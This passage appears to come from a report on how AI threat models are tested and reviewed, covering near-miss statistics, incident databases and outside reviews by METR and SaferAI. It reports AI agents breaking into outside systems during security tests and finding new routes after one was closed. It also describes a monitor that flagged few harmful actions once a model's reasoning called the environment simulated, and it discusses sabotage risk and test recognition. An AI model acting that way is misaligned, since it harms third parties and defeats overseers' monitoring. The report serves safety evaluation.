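Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the June alarm, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. In July, staff made the common mistake of closing only the route that the agents had used. The agents still had impossible tasks and a way to share what they learned, so they found another route.

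Researchers can also turn incidents into tests. Anthropic built a simulated version of the PyPI incident and found that Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates may not carry over to ordinary use. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated.

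It is tempting to estimate the risk of catastrophe from near misses, but counting them adds less than it seems to. Suppose a developer records 20 near misses in five years, or four a year, and none becomes a catastrophe. The 95% upper limit on the chance that a near miss escalates is about 3/20, so the upper limit on the rate of catastrophes is 4 × 3/20 = 0.6 per year. This is the same limit as before. With $n$ near misses in $T$ years, $n$ always cancels out:

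$$\frac{n}{T} \times \frac{3}{n} = \frac{3}{T}$$

To do better, the developer needs separate evidence about what would have to go wrong for a near miss to escalate, and how likely that is.

Extrapolating from the size of past incidents is no more reliable. Suppose researchers have records of 100 incidents that each cost at least $1 million, and the share that cost more than $x$ million dollars is $x^{-\alpha}$. If their best estimate of $\alpha$ is 1, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.2. The chance that an incident costs more than $10 billion is then anywhere from 1 in 63,000 to 1 in 1,600. The calculation also assumes that the largest incidents follow the same curve as the small ones, which can't be confirmed with data on small incidents.

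The worst events may have different causes from near misses. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. But several of its pathways to loss of control involve a model that works quietly for a long time. A model that was good at this would leave few near misses, so a developer who learned only from clumsy break-ins might prepare for the wrong danger.

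### Which incidents get reported

Incident databases collect what people notice and choose to report. Anthropic's first disclosure involved three organisations, and the two it managed to reach had not detected the break-ins. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on July 21. Its first search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed some of the relevant records. It discovered the fourth incident in August, but that incident had happened in January, so when Anthropic published its February report, it did not know that one of its models had already broken into outside systems.

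Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Few organisations could search so thoroughly, and victims of attacks often have no records of what the AI model did. Google's incidents happened in May but became public only in September. So known break-ins rose sharply over the summer mainly because companies were looking for them.

The count is also misleading because a database could list Anthropic's four incidents, Meta's one and Google's three separately, but Irregular attributes the Meta and Google cases to the same problem that affected Anthropic. As evidence about containment, they are closer to one observation than to eight, like the three reactor cores that melted at Fukushima after the same tsunami.

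The incidents provide more information about how models behave, since several different models attacked real systems. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 again took unauthorised actions in a separate test run by the UK's AI Security Institute. A configuration error can't explain that case, because the Institute deliberately gave the model internet access.

Databases can also include events that harmed nobody. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025) is an entry in an incident monitor whose contents are not the organisation's official views. The entry's AI-generated summary describes three flaws that researchers found and Google fixed, and mentions no victims, but the monitor classified it as a case in which harm had occurred. Someone who scored a threat model against this database in spring 2026 would have counted those flaws and missed the January break-in.

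Some attacks that use AI are easier to detect than others, too. Anthropic could detect the spies because they used its service, but someone who runs an open model on their own computers leaves no such record. Outsiders also had to take much of the espionage report on trust, because it lacked the technical details they needed to investigate for themselves.

### Threat models that prevent what they predict

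A good threat model can look wrong because people acted on it. Suppose a pathway has a 20% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a developer adds a safeguard that cuts this to 2%. The chance of five years without a disaster rises from 33% to 90%. If the threat had been imaginary, that chance would have been 100%, so five years without a disaster would hardly help us tell a real threat with a good safeguard from a threat that never existed.

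Blocked attempts provide better evidence. If a safeguard regularly stops people who are trying to follow the pathway, the threat is real, although some of those people would have failed anyway.

Developers can also replay an incident to see which safeguards would have stopped it. The security tests had run without the usual protections, so Anthropic checked whether several of those protections would have stopped the first three incidents. The filters that normally block cyberattacks would have stopped all three. A monitor that reviews records afterwards, described in the August Risk Report, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers removed that reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

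A replay of this kind tests one term of Anthropic's August formula, the share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent. But it can cover only attacks that have already happened. A monitor designed after an incident should do well on that incident, so its success there is weak evidence of how well it would do on the next one.

Acting on a threat model can also cause harm. Developers run security tests because they worry about cyberattacks, and they switch off safeguards during those tests to measure a model's full ability. In 2026, such tests led to the break-ins.

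### Hindsight

Once people know what happened, a vague scenario can seem to have predicted it. Anthropic writes that its incidents involved no new kind of misalignment, but also that its testing "did not anticipate them". Both statements can be true, because the earlier system cards describe "reckless behaviour" but not a model attacking strangers through a badly configured test. The threat model's score therefore depends on which of these descriptions a judge looks for.

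Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The alarm of June 27 seems obvious now, but the staff on call didn't know what would follow. To judge their decision fairly, a reviewer would need to know how many similar alarms had not been followed by an incident.

An evaluator can test how readily judges see a match by mixing invented incidents with real ones, much as Stevens and colleagues slipped a fake entry into the New York results. Suppose the judges match a threat model to eight of ten real incidents. If they also match it to seven of ten invented ones, the threat model is so vague that its eight successes mean little. If they match it to only one invented incident, the eight are impressive. The judges must not know which incidents are real, so this works best with little-known incidents or with judges who haven't followed the news.

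## Would outside reviewers catch a bad threat model?

Outside reviewers can catch a bad threat model if they see the evidence behind it. They have found wrong calculations, weak evidence and some threats the writers had ignored. They have been less reliable at judging whether a threat model is complete. Reviewers with internal access accepted two different lists of pathways from Anthropic as sufficient, but neither list covered the way its models broke into outside organisations in 2026.

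### The review of the US bioterrorism assessment

The closest precedent is the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) first completed in 2006 and had to repeat every two years. Like the writers of AI threat models, its analysts had to assess catastrophes with almost no past cases to learn from, using details that would be dangerous to publish. DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to set up a committee to review the work.

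The committee was highly critical. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) reports that the analysts had not treated terrorists as intelligent adversaries and had made their models needlessly complex. *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (National Research Council, 2008) also describes mathematical and statistical mistakes that corrupted the results, and models far more detailed than the data could support.

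The committee could find these faults without waiting for a terrorist attack, because the mathematical mistakes and the assumption that attackers never change their plans were wrong whether or not one happened. But it could hardly have found the mathematical mistakes in a public summary, because it needed to see how the models worked.

The committee also asked outside experts for better ways to model terrorists' behaviour and explained how each would apply to the assessment. DHS (2008) wrote a technical response to a draft it had received in January for a security check. The final version came out on September 26, the same year the next assessment was due. DHS promised to adopt all recommendations that were "credible, substantiated and actionable", which left the department to decide which ones qualified.

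### Grading what developers publish

Most outside reviewers of AI threat models see only what developers publish. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grading developers' safety frameworks from A to F on seven criteria. One criterion, "credibility", covers the choice of threat models. Graders ask whether a clear causal path leads from the framework's measures to an acceptable level of risk, whether evidence supports it, and whether experts agree.

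The paper advises against a single overall grade. A framework with Fs for credibility and robustness and As for everything else would average between a B and a C, even though its safeguards might address the wrong threats. The paper illustrates the rubric with invented frameworks and leaves grading real ones to others.

SaferAI has since graded real frameworks with its own criteria. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria, each from 0 to 100%. Risk modelling makes up a tenth of the total score. The table shows the scores of the five companies with the best-known models, with the weight of each part in brackets.

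| Developer | Uses and publishes risk models (40%) | Explains its method (40%) | Outside validation (20%) | Risk modelling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 50% | 39% | 25% | 41% |
| xAI | 50% | 2% | 50% | 31% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 21% | 50% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 9% | 25% | 18% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 9% | 0% | 13% |

The other seven companies scored between 4% and 15%. xAI did well because it had published five concrete steps someone might take to design a biological or chemical weapon with AI, although it hardly explained how it builds its threat models. No company published the probability and severity of its scenarios. None scored above 10% for open-ended testing to discover unknown kinds of risk, the criterion most relevant to completeness.

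Ratings like these are good for detecting changes in a company's promises. Google DeepMind had promised in an earlier framework to update its safety arguments as its threat models changed, but in the September 2025 version it said only that it might update them if monitoring showed a need, and SaferAI lowered the company's score. The ratings also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that SaferAI had graded.

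### Would another grader give the same score?

Nobody seems to have published a test in which separate teams grade the same AI frameworks using the same criteria. At SaferAI, one researcher gave the initial scores for risk modelling, two others checked them, and the team discussed its disagreements until few remained. This probably made the scores more consistent, but it doesn't show what an independent grader would have given. Alaga and colleagues warned that graders using their rubric might score inconsistently, and CVSS users often disagree even though its rules are much more specific.

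A small disagreement between graders could change the ranking. If another grader gave Meta 25% instead of 50% for using and publishing risk models, the next step down on SaferAI's scale, Meta's risk modelling score would fall from 41% to 31%, the same as xAI's.

Other scorecards do rank the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope, because other raters also count safety research and reports on individual models, so the comparison doesn't measure how reliable the graders are. A proper test would be easy to run, since the frameworks and SaferAI's criteria are public. Two teams could score the frameworks separately and publish how closely their scores agree before discussing them.

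### A published threat model can still be wrong

Even perfect agreement between graders would not show that a threat model is right. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a framework describes a process, and can't tell whether that process is any good. xAI's five steps would presumably have earned the same score even if xAI had missed an easier route for attackers.

Anthropic's 50% score for outside validation is another example. Anthropic got it for saying that it expected its security audits to include independent validation of the threat modelling. It made no such statement about its threat models for weapons or loss of control. A company that matched the best score on every risk modelling criterion would reach 49%, even if it found no pathway that its competitors had missed.

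A low score doesn't prove that a threat model is bad, either. Google DeepMind may have detailed threat models that it keeps private, and SaferAI's researchers could not give it credit for them.

### Reviews with access to internal material

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments with access to unpublished material. Anthropic started with a trial run, which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for possible future obligations. It covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would cause a catastrophe through sabotage.

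METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows how much a reviewer can learn by asking questions. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not taught the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model to do this. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The mistake mattered because Anthropic relied partly on reading the model's reasoning to catch bad intentions.

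METR's list of objections shrank from 17 minor and 6 significant to 9 minor and 3 significant, some of which were new. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. It also wanted to check Anthropic's answers with employees who hadn't seen them, but had interviewed only one before it published.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the next assessment, of Claude Opus 4.6. METR's two main objections were that the model might have recognised Anthropic's tests and that there was little evidence about the limits of its abilities. For those limits, Anthropic relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, but five had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up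 might have pressured them.

METR also noticed a threat that Anthropic had "assumed away". Misaligned behaviour might spread between copies of the model outside the company and then reach the copies inside, but Anthropic had limited its overall assessment to internal use. After Anthropic revised its report, METR withdrew this objection and seven others.

In May 2026, METR (2026) was more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. It concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. Anthropic had considered what would happen if AI could do all the research, but had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before then. It had also counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) considered Anthropic's planned changes and reached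 the same conclusion. Anthropic estimated this speedup in its August report, though it may have done so for reasons other than METR's criticism.

Despite these objections, METR agreed each time that the risk of catastrophe was low or very low. It often had evidence that Anthropic had not presented. For Opus 4.6, METR was confident partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but it didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release the model.

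Preparing for a review can also uncover problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company came across the records of the fourth break-in while gathering material for METR.

### The lists that METR accepted

In both sabotage reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that low risk on every listed pathway meant low risk overall. The list had nine pathways in October 2025 and eight in March 2026, after Anthropic dropped leaks that sabotage the developer. Anthropic may have had a good reason to drop that pathway, and METR had considered its risk low for the earlier models.

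Neither list included a model that attacks outside organisations during a security test. The first such break-in had already happened, unnoticed, by the time of METR's March review. The break-ins were far from catastrophic, so METR may still have been right about the overall risk. But METR agreed without warning of this kind of attack, which several models then carried out.

METR's reviewers worked through Anthropic's pathways in order, which probably made it harder for them to think of others. In the same way, mechanics hardly noticed when branches were missing from a fault tree. The two gaps METR found, in March and May, were both close to threats Anthropic had already described.

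### Safety cases and auditors

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It now requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Reviews at these points can stop a release, whereas METR reviewed Opus 4.6 after it was public. For an outside check, OpenAI would also need reviewers who don't work for the company.

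A safety case helps a reviewer by setting out the claims its conclusion depends on. According to Stelling and colleagues, developers typically argue that a model can't cause the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that the model is unlikely to try. A reviewer can look for weaknesses in each argument, but all three concern harms somebody has already thought of. The developer needs a separate argument that the list of harms is complete.

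Anthropic makes that argument explicitly in its August report, under the claim that its threat modelling is sufficient. The argument takes up about two pages, compared with nine for the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. The whole assessment depends on this argument, though a short argument can still be a good one. The report also includes a review by Claude, but this can't replace an outside review because the assessment is about the danger from Claude models.

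Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before those standards exist.

Auditors could check whether a company followed its own procedures, whether its safeguards work, or whether it identified the right threats. Only the last check tests the threat model. In the policy that SaferAI graded, Anthropic committed to outside reviews about once a year, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under those terms, an auditor could approve a threat model that omitted the most important pathway, as long as the required people had signed it.

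### What reviewers can see but not publish

A reviewer of a biological threat model has to see pathways that nobody should publish. The bioterrorism review suggests that this problem is manageable, since the public could still read 272 pages about the assessment's faults after the security check. Governments could give security clearance to reviewers of AI threat models, who could then publish the kinds of error they found without describing the pathways.

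Commercial secrets may be a bigger obstacle. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have reached different conclusions from it.

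The public can learn something new even from a heavily redacted review. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic publicly estimated that its research had sped up less than twofold, but added in the private version of its August report that the true figure was plausibly higher.

The terms of METR's reviews have changed over time:

| Review | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication | What happened |
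|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, answers from staff | Check before publication | No changes |
| METR, March 2026 | Unredacted report, draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Could veto or redact | METR reworded one minor point |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Internal report only | Could veto or redact | No redactions |
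| METR, November 2026 | Private report and extensive internal data | Could redact, but METR could disclose that it had | Most of the key evidence redacted |

The November terms are better for readers in one respect. METR can at least tell them that something was redacted, whereas a veto can hide a bad review completely.

### Who chooses the reviewers?

Anthropic decided what METR could see, and the six companies will hire their own auditors. A reviewer who is too harsh may lose access or a contract. None of the 12 companies in SaferAI's ratings had committed to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. METR reports that Anthropic's checks did not change its conclusions, which is encouraging, but that depended on Anthropic's goodwill. Raters can have conflicts of interest too. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that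 came third in its ratings.

DHS also commissioned the review of its own work, which was damning, but it didn't set up the committee itself. AI developers could likewise ask an independent scientific body or a regulator to choose the reviewers and guarantee their access. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company from outside its board, could do part of this. According to thezvi, the trust had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it. He recommends that it do so next time.

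### Asking reviewers to write their own threat model first

Reviewers could avoid being influenced by the developer's list if they wrote their own before reading it, as independent teams would. METR took two weeks to draft its review of the Opus 4.6 report, so adding a few days for this step seems realistic. But METR's staff have now read several of Anthropic's lists, so people who haven't seen them should write the new one.

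A developer could also measure how often reviewers notice a gap, by deleting a pathway from some copies of its threat model. The result would show how much reassurance to take from a review that finds nothing missing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a threat model has a serious gap, and that reviewers notice such gaps 30% of the time and never raise false alarms. If they report no gap, the chance that there is one is still

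$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.41$$

If reviewers notice 90% of gaps, the chance falls to about 9%. The test would probably make reviewers look better than they are, because they are more likely to notice that a list lacks a pathway the developer already knows about than one nobody has thought of.
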